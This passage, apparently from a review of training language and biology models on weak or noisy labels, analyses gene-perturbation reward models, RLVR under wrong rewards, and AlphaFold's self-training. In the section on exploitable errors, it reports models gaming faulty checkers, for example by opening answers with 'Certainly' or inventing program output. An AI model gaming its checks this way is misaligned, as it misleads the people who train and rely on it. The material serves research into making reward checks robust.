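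With labels from only one of the six labellers, the average was 66.9, so using several added 1.6 points. Fine-tuning the answering model directly on the questions gave 60.4. The fine-tuned model was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it gave one answer rather than eight, but it had the advantage of also having trained on RPE1.

The reward model was also useful on the unseen cell line, where it averaged 64.0, compared with 55.6 for always giving the most common answer. It did less well on the direction of change in K562 cells, where it scored 88.3, while always answering "up" would score 89.6.

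Chan and colleagues present the judge's 50.7 as evidence that the student outperformed its teacher. But a judge that had the measured outcome could choose an answer that matched it. This one did worse than taking a single answer, so it almost certainly didn't have the outcome during the test. It did have the outcome when it produced the training labels, so the student beat a teacher that had less information than when it labelled the training data. The student had 4 billion parameters and the judge had 32 billion, so "weak" here describes the labels rather than the size of the labeller. Using a 4-billion-parameter judge instead made no difference (68.6), which suggests that the judge's knowledge of biology contributed less than the measured outcomes did.

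### Testing the claim about curation

The main evidence for curation comes from RPE1, where a reward model trained on 100,000 selected traces scored about 64.5 and one trained on all 351,000 scored 64.0. Chan and colleagues don't describe a comparison with 100,000 traces chosen at random, which might have done just as well if the benefit of more traces levels off before that point. As with Alibaba's agreement filter, the smaller set saves computation only in training.

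The masking results on RPE1 only partly support the method. Training only on agreed steps in agreed neighbourhoods gave 63.4, compared with 60.6 for agreed steps in disputed neighbourhoods, 57.5 for disputed steps in agreed neighbourhoods, and 52.4 for disputed steps in disputed neighbourhoods. This is the order the method predicts, but the first group made up about 62% of the labels, so some of the difference may come from the much smaller size of the other groups. When Chan and colleagues added each of the other groups to the first, the results were 64.2, 64.7 and 64.2, so the labels marked unreliable on both measures helped about as much as the others.

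The reward model trained on all the traces did best when a different model, rbio1, answered the questions. Rbio1 was trained specifically on gene perturbation. On its answers, the reward model trained on all the traces averaged 73.7, while the two trained on selected traces averaged 72.3 and 72.4 and did worse in every cell line.

Models trained on the selected sets did best on a task unlike their training data, in which they had to work out how a DNA variant leads to a disease through the pathways recorded in the KEGG database. Their F1 was 88.9 with CellProfiler neighbourhoods and 89.1 with ESM neighbourhoods, compared with 87.4 for the model trained on the full set. Chan and colleagues call this a "less-is-more" effect. But every accuracy they report for the task matches a whole number of questions out of 290, the combined size of the dataset's validation and test sets. If the models were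 scored on those 290 questions, the full-set model got 242 right and the selected-set models got 245 and 244, a difference of two or three questions.

They attribute the effect to selection removing noisy, conflicting labels from the full set. If so, the labels with the highest reliability scores should transfer best to the new task. The next table gives accuracy on the KEGG task when the reward model was trained on only some of the groups within the selected traces.

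| Steps used in training | CellProfiler neighbourhoods | ESM neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, in agreed neighbourhoods | 82.4% | 79.0% |
| Agreed, in disputed neighbourhoods | 84.5% | 83.1% |
| Disputed, in agreed neighbourhoods | 81.7% | 84.1% |
| Disputed, in disputed neighbourhoods | 80.3% | 85.2% |
| First and fourth groups together | 85.5% | 86.2% |

With ESM neighbourhoods, the order is the reverse of what the method predicts. The supposedly least reliable group beat the most reliable one by 18 questions, and the most reliable one did worse than taking a single answer (80.7%). In both columns, the best-scoring combination was the most reliable group plus the least reliable. Each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance may explain part of the order. Even so, these results give no reason to think the two scores pick out the labels that transfer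 best.

### Are the steps sound?

Every result so far depends only on final answers. Chan and colleagues infer from these results that the reward model recognises sound reasoning, but no expert checked a sample of the steps in either the main experiments or the appendices.

Chan and colleagues' reward model may be acting partly as an outcome reward model, judging the final answer, as several reward models did in mathematics. They tried several ways of combining the step scores into one score for the whole trace. Taking the average, or only the score of the last step, which contains the answer, generally worked better than taking the lowest score. If the model were good at finding false steps, the lowest score should work well, because a single false step makes an argument unsound. They don't report training an ordinary outcome reward model on the same traces, although the experiments had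 already provided the labels for it. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell what the step labels added.

A reward model could also do well by learning which genes respond to almost anything. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, tested a baseline that ignores which gene was silenced and predicts only from how often the second gene changed in the training data. On PerturbQA's K562 questions, the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.813, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.13. With an area that large, some cut-off must give an F1 of at least about 66. The reward model trained on all the traces scored 58.1 on the same questions. (The baseline would still need some way of finding a good cut-off.)

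The same baseline is useless to a biologist who wants to know which genes to silence to change a particular gene. To measure this, Yuan and colleagues kept that gene fixed and checked how well each method ranked the silenced genes. The baseline scored 0.500, which is chance. A simple vote based on how silencing related genes had affected that gene scored 0.711, without any language model. Language models often did poorly because they could produce a plausible explanation linking almost any pair of genes. On a drug dataset where 29% of the true answers were yes, one model answered yes 92% of the time.

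PerturbQA's original scoring also compares silenced genes for a fixed second gene, and SUMMER scored only 0.58 to 0.61 on differential expression by this measure. *SynthPert* (2025) used the original scoring and reported clearly better results than SUMMER in all four cell lines, after training on reasoning traces written by another model. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind, in which OpenAI's o4-mini writes the traces and a model judge filters them before a smaller model trains on them. Chan and colleagues instead pooled all the gene pairs, so we can't tell from their scores whether the reward model learned about particular perturbations or mainly about which genes respond often.

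A model can also give a wrong reason for a right answer. In *PertReason*, Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing models' reasons with reference mechanisms that they built automatically. Each mechanism is a chain of known interactions from the silenced gene, or from a drug's target, to the gene that responds, and must be consistent with the measured outcome. They counted a model's reason as correct if it formed a connected chain and included at least half of the reference links.

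A four-billion-parameter model trained on both outcomes and mechanisms gave the right answer with a wrong reason on 42% of questions when the prompt included no pathways. Adding candidate pathways to the prompt reduced this to 0.8%, partly because the model could copy links from them. Balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the three possible answers, up, down and unchanged) rose only from 69.5% to 70.4%, so a test of final answers alone would have missed the drop in wrong reasons.

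These reference mechanisms are weak labels too. A biology expert audited 160 of them and judged 58% supported by the literature, 39% uncertain and 3% unsupported. A model can also lose credit for a valid mechanism that differs from the reference. Still, fine-tuning on both outcomes and mechanisms gave a balanced accuracy of 68.1%, compared with 61.3% for outcomes alone. Kim and colleagues checked that the same amount of extra training on outcomes didn't produce the same gain. The exception was a test on combinations of two perturbations, where adding the mechanisms lowered accuracy slightly. So automatic labels for reasoning can improve predictions, and an audit of 160 examples was enough to roughly estimate their quality.

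### rbio1

Istrate, Milletari and colleagues (2025) trained rbio1, a three-billion-parameter language model, without any step labels. They used reinforcement learning on PerturbQA's first question and compared two main sources of reward.

- A hard reward comes from the experiment. The model gets 1 if its answer matches the measured outcome and 0 if it doesn't.
- A soft reward comes from another model's prediction. If a biological model gives an 80% probability that silencing the gene changes the second one, the answer "yes" earns 0.8.

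In the main experiment with soft rewards, the biological model was a very small neural network. It learned from outcomes measured in three cell lines, and its predictions for the fourth became the rewards. Istrate and colleagues describe this as training without additional experimental data. That is true of the fourth cell line, but the network still depended on experiments on the other three.

This training raised the language model's F1 from 23.1 to 66.9 with soft rewards and to 75.0 with hard rewards from all four cell lines. Telling the model to reason step by step during the test raised these scores to 71.4 and 78.6. With a fifth of the data, soft rewards did about as well as hard ones (58.8 and 57.8), and a mixture of the two reached 64.8, so predicted outcomes can usefully supplement a small set of measured ones.

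These scores are higher than the 58.8 that Chan and colleagues' reward model got on the same question, but the two papers aren't directly comparable. SUMMER scores 69.5 in one and 39.3 in the other, where a different language model answered the questions. A better comparison is the experiment in which rbio1 wrote the answers and the reward model chose among them. On differential expression, rbio1's single answers averaged 74.7, close to the result for hard rewards from all four cell lines, so RPE1 was probably not new to it. The reward model raised this only to 75.4, and even a perfect choice among the eight answers would have given 75.8. rbio1 had already learned from the measured outcomes, and step scores could add little.

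Almost all the improvement came on the direction-of-change task, which wasn't part of rbio1's training. The reward model raised the average on that task from 36.1 to 72.0, but always answering "up" gets 64.5, so most of the gain was available without judging any reasoning.

Soft rewards can mislead the language model when the biological model is wrong. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, a general-audience account of rbio1, acknowledges that these rewards could produce an inaccurate model and says the team guarded against this by comparing rbio1 with other language models. The comparison shows that the rewards helped overall, but it doesn't measure how much harm the wrong ones did.

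## Reinforcement learning when some of the answers are wrong

Some of the rewards used to train rbio1 came from another model's predictions, some of which were wrong. The effect of wrong rewards is easiest to study in mathematics and programming, where researchers can take correct answers and corrupt a known share of them. Some of these researchers report that wrong rewards work almost as well as correct ones, while others report that any share of wrong answers harms training.

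Most of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same question, and an automatic check gives each one a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then computes a number for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

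Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers match the answer key, each of those two has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six has −0.58. If all eight match, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Gains from wrong and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. (This Shao is not the author of DeepSeekMath-V2.)

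| The reward goes to | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Answers that match the correct key | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a wrong key | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have been able to do most of what it appeared to learn. Shao and colleagues found that training strengthened one habit, writing solutions in the style of a Python program without running any code. The model did better when it worked this way, and the habit's frequency rose from 65% to over 90%, even with uninformative rewards. The same rewards often did not improve models from the Llama and OLMo families.

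Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. With random rewards, the pushes towards and away from any behaviour should cancel out on average. But GRPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of a piece of text, and in a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours whatever the model already does often. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), cites its finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also reports that training the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems produced steady improvement with correct rewards, but little or none with random or wrong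 ones.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it found that the effect of the limit was too small to carry a signal, and that random rewards also improved models outside the Qwen family. A later experiment supports the second finding. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on prompts that told it to solve a maths problem but contained a string of random tokens instead of a problem, and assigned rewards by coin toss. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Because the prompts contained no question to answer and the rewards contained no information, this training can only have brought out an ability the model already had.

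A large gain from noisy labels is therefore weak evidence that the labels were any good. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running the same training with random rewards as a control and testing on several model families.

### Re-checking the wrong answers

The wrong answer key in the 2025 experiment consisted of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mistakes on a large set of problems. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of these supposed mistakes and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. Other answers were equivalent to the original key but written differently, and the automatic comparison had missed this.

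They then re-checked the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a program compared these with the supposedly wrong answer, and GPT-5 judged whether any remaining differences were only a matter of form. Zhu and Kang inspected samples of 100 by hand and revised the judge's instructions until they found no errors in a sample. They removed 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers. (If the true share were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more right answers only about 1% of the time. The first sample may have been unlucky, or some right answers may remain, in which case the experiment understates the harm.)

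Training on these wrong answers instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME competition and 8.5 on the AMC. Training on the wrong answers was no better than rewarding the format alone. In the 2025 experiment, the gap on MATH-500 had been only five points, and wrong answers had clearly beaten the format reward.

The average drop in score across five tests grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang found no share small enough to be harmless. The model trained only on wrong answers also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when each had several attempts, so the training had reduced the range of problems it could solve.

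The paper attributes the damage to a loop of confirmation bias. Because the wrong answers came from the model itself, it could easily produce them again. It earned 149% more reward when graded against the wrong answer key than against the correct one, and it soon stopped exploring alternatives. Its answers also became shorter, falling from 1,343 tokens (pieces of text) to 932 on AIME.

Several research groups had proposed versions of GRPO designed to cope better with noise or make training more stable. Zhu and Kang tried five of them with half the answers wrong. Some correct biases in the calculation, some skip groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and some change the limit on each update. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every test, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct answers. The version that corrects for a known error rate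 failed even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rate.

### Human errors in BIRD

Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people, because a dataset in which every error is the model's own is artificial. They took a random sample of 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset for translating ordinary English questions into SQL, the language of database queries. One researcher proposed corrections where they were needed, and a second checked them independently. Of the 600 queries, 372 (62%) were wrong.

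They then trained five models, ranging from 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original 600 examples and on the corrected ones. They tested the models on a separate set of 498 questions, 161 of which another team had already corrected. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate. The algorithm that corrects for a known error rate did not reliably help here either.

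This is the most direct evidence in the dispute that expert correction is worth paying for, because the errors were real and the test was clean. But both training sets had 600 examples, so the experiment doesn't compare equal spending. Having two people check 600 queries by hand might cost as much as collecting many thousands of uncorrected queries, and a larger uncorrected set might have closed some of the gap.

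### Models that tolerate wrong answers

A month later, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that models tolerated wrong answers much better. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science questions, and puzzles about graphs (networks of linked points). For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. For some of these questions, they then replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer.

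In most settings, models trained with up to 30% of the training answers wrong were nearly as accurate on new questions as models trained on correct answers. In mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved when 70% of the answers were wrong, but Llama's performance declined at 50%. Qwen's performance on graph puzzles also declined at 50%.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and Kang call a loss of 1.5 points at 10% measurable, but the same loss would also count as "close". Rahman and colleagues built their wrong answers much as Shao and colleagues did, so some of those answers may also have been right. If 16% of them were, the true share of wrong answers would be about 59% rather than 70%, which is still a lot. The difference between models is harder to explain away.

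Rahman and colleagues found that the models that coped best with wrong answers were slow to "saturate", which they define as the average reward reaching 99% of its maximum during training. They measured saturation in a separate experiment with only eight training questions, all with correct answers.

| Model and subject | Updates before saturation | Gain on a related test before saturation |
|---|---|---|
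| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama3.2-3B, mathematics | 55 | 10.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, science | 268 | 14.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 161 | 6.4 points |
| Llama3.2-3B, science | 61 | 1.8 points |

A model that reaches full reward in 55 updates has probably memorised the eight answers, whereas one that takes 300 has had to find methods for solving the problems, and these methods carry over to new ones. Llama's reward in mathematics rose almost as fast with wrong answers in the key as with a correct key, however many of the answers were wrong, which is also consistent with memorising.

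How quickly a model saturates is only a rough guide to how many wrong answers it can tolerate, though. Qwen2.5-Math-7B took 150 updates to saturate on graph puzzles, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B took 161 on science. Despite these similar numbers, Rahman and colleagues report that Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong answers in science but that their performance declined at 50% on graph puzzles.

The other predictor is faithfulness, meaning that the written reasoning supports the final answer. A language model judged this for samples of the answers. In mathematics, the reasoning supported far fewer of Llama's correct answers than Qwen's. Llama's answers were more varied, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain its failure. Faithfulness alone didn't separate the models in the other two subjects, but the variety of answers with faithful reasoning separated them in all three. Since the judge was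 a model, the evidence for this predictor consists of weak labels.

In the most useful experiment, Rahman and colleagues tried to repair a model that had failed, the base version of Llama3.2-3B. They tested two kinds of preparation before reinforcement learning. One was further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The other was fine-tuning on solutions to 43,500 problems, either with the full reasoning or with only the final solution. With 70% of the answers wrong, the model learned substantially only after both the pretraining and the fine-tuning on full reasoning. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning on final solutions gave modest gains, and fine-tuning without the pretraining gave none. Fine-tuning on full reasoning also raised the model's faithfulness and delayed saturation, as the explanation predicts.

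However, Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning traces that ended in the correct answer, so the model tolerated errors in a set of about 2,000 questions after training on 43,500 checked examples. This approach could still be worthwhile in a specialist field if the earlier training can use an easier subject with an answer key, such as school mathematics, but the experiment used only mathematics.

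### When a faulty check still works

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out mathematically how many errors training can survive. Suppose a check accepts right answers at a rate *a* and wrong answers at a rate *b*, and define

*J* = *a* − *b*

If the model currently gives the right answer with probability *q*, its average reward is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* = *b* + *qJ*

The average right answer earns *a*, which is (1 − *q*)*J* above this average, and the average wrong answer earns *b*, which is *qJ* below it. GRPO divides both differences by the standard deviation, which changes their size but not their sign. So training makes right answers more common if *J* is positive and wrong answers more common if *J* is negative. If *J* is zero, training doesn't push consistently in either direction.

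If a check accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.5. When the model is right half the time, the average reward is 0.55, with right answers averaging 0.25 more and wrong ones 0.25 less. Dividing by the standard deviation gives expected advantages of about +0.5 and −0.5, compared with +1 and −1 for a perfect check. The model still improves, but at about half the speed. If the check instead accepted 30% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, *J* would be −0.5 and the model would get steadily worse.

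Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", because noise slows training but doesn't change where it ends, as long as *J* is positive. By their calculation, a *J* of 0.5 means about twice as many updates as training without noise. The earlier rule for random error would require four times as many labels, because it allows for chance variation in the sample, whereas Rad and colleagues treat each update as an average over very many answers. Their result also assumes that the model sometimes gives the right answer at the start, and that nothing in the training holds it close to its starting point. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which makes the final accuracy depend on *J*.

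They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the results of the check. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
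| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, but the claim about the final result is less certain because training stopped after two passes through the data, before the noisier runs could have caught up. The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 also suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. Some models are more fragile than *J* predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though *J* was 0.4.

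In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped the results for a whole group of answers at once, which reverses every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability *p*, the expected advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one, or 40% of it when *p* is 30%. At that noise level, the average test score on Python problems fell by about two points. In a small check on GPQA's science questions, with one run per setting, the best score was 60.3% with 30% noise and 60.0% without noise.

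### Why a wrong answer key is different

Both research teams redrew the errors at random throughout training. Rad and colleagues gave each answer its own chance of being misjudged, while Plesner and colleagues did this for each group of answers, every time the model saw the question again. A model that sees a question several times will therefore usually get more correct rewards than wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues point out that their controlled experiments don't represent a checker that keeps making the same mistakes.

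A wrong entry in an answer key causes the same error on every pass through the data. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15 but the key lists 12. The check rejects every right answer, so *a* is 0. If the model answers 12 in half of its wrong attempts, *b* is 0.5 and *J* is −0.5 on that question, and each pass pushes the model further towards 12. If the model never answers 12, the check rejects every attempt and *J* is 0, so the model learns nothing from the question but is not harmed by it.

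Averaging *J* over the dataset hides this. If 30% of the keys are wrong in this way, *J* is 1 on 70% of questions and −0.5 on the rest, for an average of 0.55. A check that makes fresh errors on 30% of answers has a lower *J*, 0.4. Yet a model that learned each question separately would eventually get every question right with fresh errors, but 30% wrong with the faulty key.

The same applies to many scientific datasets. Even a random measurement error stays the same once it is in the answer key, so training on that result ten times doesn't average it out. Only similar examples with correct labels can do that.

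Models don't learn each question separately, so training on questions with correct keys can also improve a model's answers to questions with wrong keys, as in the neighbourhood theory of weak-to-strong generalization. This suggests why memorising matters so much in Rahman and colleagues' results. A model can get a question right despite a wrong key if it has learned general methods from the other questions, but not if it has memorised each answer.

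So most of the disagreement comes from the kind of error. Fresh errors mainly slow training, while persistent errors that match the model's own mistakes lower its accuracy by an amount that depends on how well it generalises. One of the algorithms that failed for Zhu and Kang was designed for errors that occur independently at a known rate, and a wrong answer key doesn't produce errors of that kind. But *J* doesn't explain every result. In Zhu and Kang's experiment with only wrong answers, *J* was zero or negative on every training question, yet accuracy on new questions ended up near the level reached with the format reward instead of collapsing. The model was probably still learning how to present an answer, which helps on any question.

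### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Even when the answer key is right, the check against it can be faulty. Gupta and Joshi found that checks based on fixed rules mostly err by rejecting right answers, for instance by not treating 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Language models used as judges more often accept wrong answers, which is more dangerous because the model being trained can learn what gets accepted.

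Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such faults into a check for decimal arithmetic. When the check rejected right answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid that format, and the fault only delayed training. When the check accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct check, according to the figures in Gupta and Joshi's survey. When the check accepted any answer containing "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write something resembling a program and then invent its output.

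The error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. The model seldom triggered the fault at first, so the check looked accurate. It became inaccurate only as training made the trigger common. In the theory's terms, *J* changed as the model learned. Egashira and colleagues also tried checks that accept near misses. Training stalled when the check accepted them on both sides of the right answer, and could collapse when it accepted them on only one side. The one-sided check makes fewer errors, but the model presumably does best under it by aiming to that side. A laboratory instrument that tolerates high readings but not low ones could have the same effect.

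Rewards that come from the model itself are the easiest to exploit. Rahman and colleagues tried two that need no labels. One rewards the model for being confident in its answer, and the other for giving its most frequent answer. The confidence reward led to collapse in every setting. The majority reward helped only the models specialised in mathematics. With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B improved temporarily on science questions, then collapsed after 500 updates as it converged on a single output that always matched the majority.

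The majority reward can be accurate at first even when most of the majority answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a wrong answer is the majority with three of 16 attempts, and the other 13 attempts are wrong in different ways. The check correctly rejects those 13. As the model becomes more consistent, more attempts match the wrong majority and are rewarded. In another run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 updates while the reward itself kept rising. A limited supply of correct labels can prevent this. In one study from the survey, buying labels for 20% of the problems stopped the collapse if the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not if they chose them at random.

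### Correcting the key during training

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, use the majority answer more cautiously, to replace labels that are probably wrong. They had noticed that early in training, a model improves about as fast on questions with wrong labels as on questions with right ones, and only later falls behind on the mislabeled questions. So for a while, the model gives the right answer more often, even when the label contradicts it.

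Their method, Online Label Refinement, works as follows.

1. Train normally for the first few passes through the data. For each question, record the model's most common answer on each pass and the share of attempts that gave it.
2. Fit a straight line to those shares. The slope must be above a threshold, with 0.05 per pass working best in most of their tests.
3. Check that the current most common answer is also the one that has led most often so far.
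4. If both conditions hold, use that answer as the label. Otherwise keep the original.

Suppose the same answer is the most common on each of five passes, appearing in 2, 3, 3, 4 and then 5 of the eight attempts. Its share of attempts rises by about 0.09 per pass, so it replaces the label.

Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with 800 mathematics questions. They used two kinds of wrong label: strings the model would never produce, and wrong answers it had just produced. The table gives the model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8% before training.

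| Share of labels wrong | Never produced, plain training | Never produced, with refinement | Produced by the model, plain training | Produced by the model, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Refinement helped in every row of the table, by nearly four points on average for both kinds of error. With half the labels wrong, more than 90% of the replacements were right. The individual figures probably vary a good deal between runs, since refinement did better with 50% of the labels wrong than with 30% for both kinds of error. Yang and colleagues also generated the second kind of wrong label during training, so it always matched an answer the model was currently producing, whereas a real answer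 key stays the same.

In every row of the table, training gave a worse result when the wrong labels were answers the model could produce than when they were answers it never produces. Labels of the second kind have almost no effect, so the second column approximates training on the correct labels alone. With 90% of labels wrong, the model scored 36.2% when the 720 wrong labels were answers it never produces, and 21.7% when they were answers it could produce, which is lower than its score without training. Refinement raised the lower score only to 25.1%. A developer who knew which 80 labels were correct would do far better to train on those alone.

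The method also depends on the model being more likely at the start to give the right answer than the wrong label, as Yang and colleagues' theory assumes. If a model's most common answer is a misconception, that answer's share may rise steadily and consistently, and the method would then replace a correct label with the misconception.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that the answers and rewards seen during training are not, in general, enough to detect wrong answers that the check accepts, or to guarantee fewer of these errors without also losing right answers. They propose auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to adjust training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, these partial audits reduced the accepted errors and made correct answers more common.

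## Protein structures and genetic variants: predictions and population data as labels

Training on its own predictions made AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2021 program for predicting protein structures, more accurate, although training can collapse when a language model is rewarded for repeating its own most common answer. In 2023, DeepMind released AlphaMissense, which predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease and learned from labels that reflect only how often each variant occurs. Scientists now use both tools widely, and outside laboratories have tested them.

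### AlphaFold 2's second round of training

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one structure can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) counted about 100,000 unique proteins with measured structures, compared with billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that, after decades of experiments, measured structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Laboratories deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB).

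AlphaFold 2 takes as input a protein's sequence and an alignment, a list of related sequences from other organisms. Two positions that tend to change together over evolution probably touch in the folded protein.

1. Train a network on measured structures.
2. Use it to predict structures for 355,993 more sequences.
3. Mark the parts of each prediction where the network was unsure, and ignore them in later training.
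4. Train a new network of the same design from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from the predictions and 25% from the PDB.

The confidence rule in step 3 works position by position. A researcher's blog post, *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, explains it. For each pair of positions, the network predicts a range of possible distances. The rule compares this with the range that is typical of any two positions equally far apart along the chain:

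*D* = sum over distances of typical × ln(typical / predicted)

*D* is zero if the prediction contains nothing specific to this protein. A position's confidence is the average *D* over its pairs with positions up to 128 places away, and training ignores positions with confidence below 0.5. Suppose there were only two possible distances, near and far, and each was typically 50% likely. A prediction of 90% near would give a *D* of 0.51, just above the cutoff, while 80% near would give 0.22, well below it.

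The second network could outperform the first because its task was harder. The first network predicted each structure from the full alignment, while the second had to predict the same structure from a random part of the alignment and a cropped piece of the protein. The procedure also ran only once, kept the predictions fixed, and included measured structures throughout training. A language model trained using its own majority answer as the reward has neither fixed labels nor measured data.

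To measure how much the predicted structures helped, Jumper and colleagues trained a version of the system without them. They compared it with the full system on 87 protein domains (compact units of a protein) from CASP14, a blind competition, and on 2,261 newer PDB chains with little resemblance to known structures. They describe the improvement as considerable, although a network trained on the PDB alone was already highly accurate.

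In *OpenProteinSet*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023) later retrained AlphaFold 2 with about 270,000 predicted structures. On 90 domains from the next competition, their copy scored 73.8 out of 100 and the original scored 74.6, a difference well within the uncertainty. To save computation, they took the predictions from the finished AlphaFold 2, so they repeated the second round of training but not the first.

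### Knowing which predictions to trust

AlphaFold 2 also gives its users a confidence score, called pLDDT. It estimates, from 0 to 100, how well the distances between atoms in the prediction will match a measured structure. Jumper and colleagues checked it on 10,795 chains released after the cut-off for the training data. The best-fitting line was

actual score = 0.997 × predicted score − 1.17

A predicted score of 90 corresponds to an actual score of about 89 on average. The correlation was 0.76, so individual chains can still score much higher or lower than predicted.

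This check was possible because laboratories keep measuring structures anyway. In the CASP competition, they hold back newly solved structures until the competitors have submitted their predictions. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 Å. The next best method's was 2.8 Å. The gene-perturbation researchers had no comparable collection of checked reasoning steps.

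AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell substantially when the alignment contained fewer than about 30 sequences, so it often fails on "orphan" proteins, which have few or no known relatives. More training on predictions probably wouldn't fix this. Ahdritz and colleagues built a set of predicted structures to match the one used to train AlphaFold 2, and they excluded every protein with fewer than 200 aligned sequences. The weak labels therefore covered proteins that the predictor already handled well.

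### Models trained mostly on predictions

Newer models use far more predicted structures. In *SeedFold*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained ByteDance's structure predictor on 180,540 measured structures and 26.4 million predictions made with AlphaFold 2's weights. Half of the training examples came from each group, so each measured structure appeared, on average, about 146 times as often as each predicted one. For the 3.3 million predictions from the public AlphaFold database, they required a pLDDT of at least 80.

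The numbers are larger partly because the design changed. AlphaFold 2 had rules of three-dimensional geometry built in, such as that rotating a protein doesn't change its structure. AlphaFold 3 and its successors replaced that component with a general-purpose network, which has to learn the geometry from examples. When Zhou and colleagues removed the predicted structures partway through training, accuracy within single proteins dropped at once, while accuracy where two molecules meet changed less. The experiment doesn't show how well a model would do if it trained only on measured structures from the start, because the sudden change itself may have caused some of the drop.

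SeedFold outperformed AlphaFold 3 on most protein tasks in a test that used only newer measured structures. It correctly predicted how an antibody attaches to its target in 53% of cases, compared with 48% for AlphaFold 3. It did worse on proteins bound to DNA, at 73% compared with 79%. SeedFold's network is also unusually wide, so its gains can't all be attributed to training on predicted structures.

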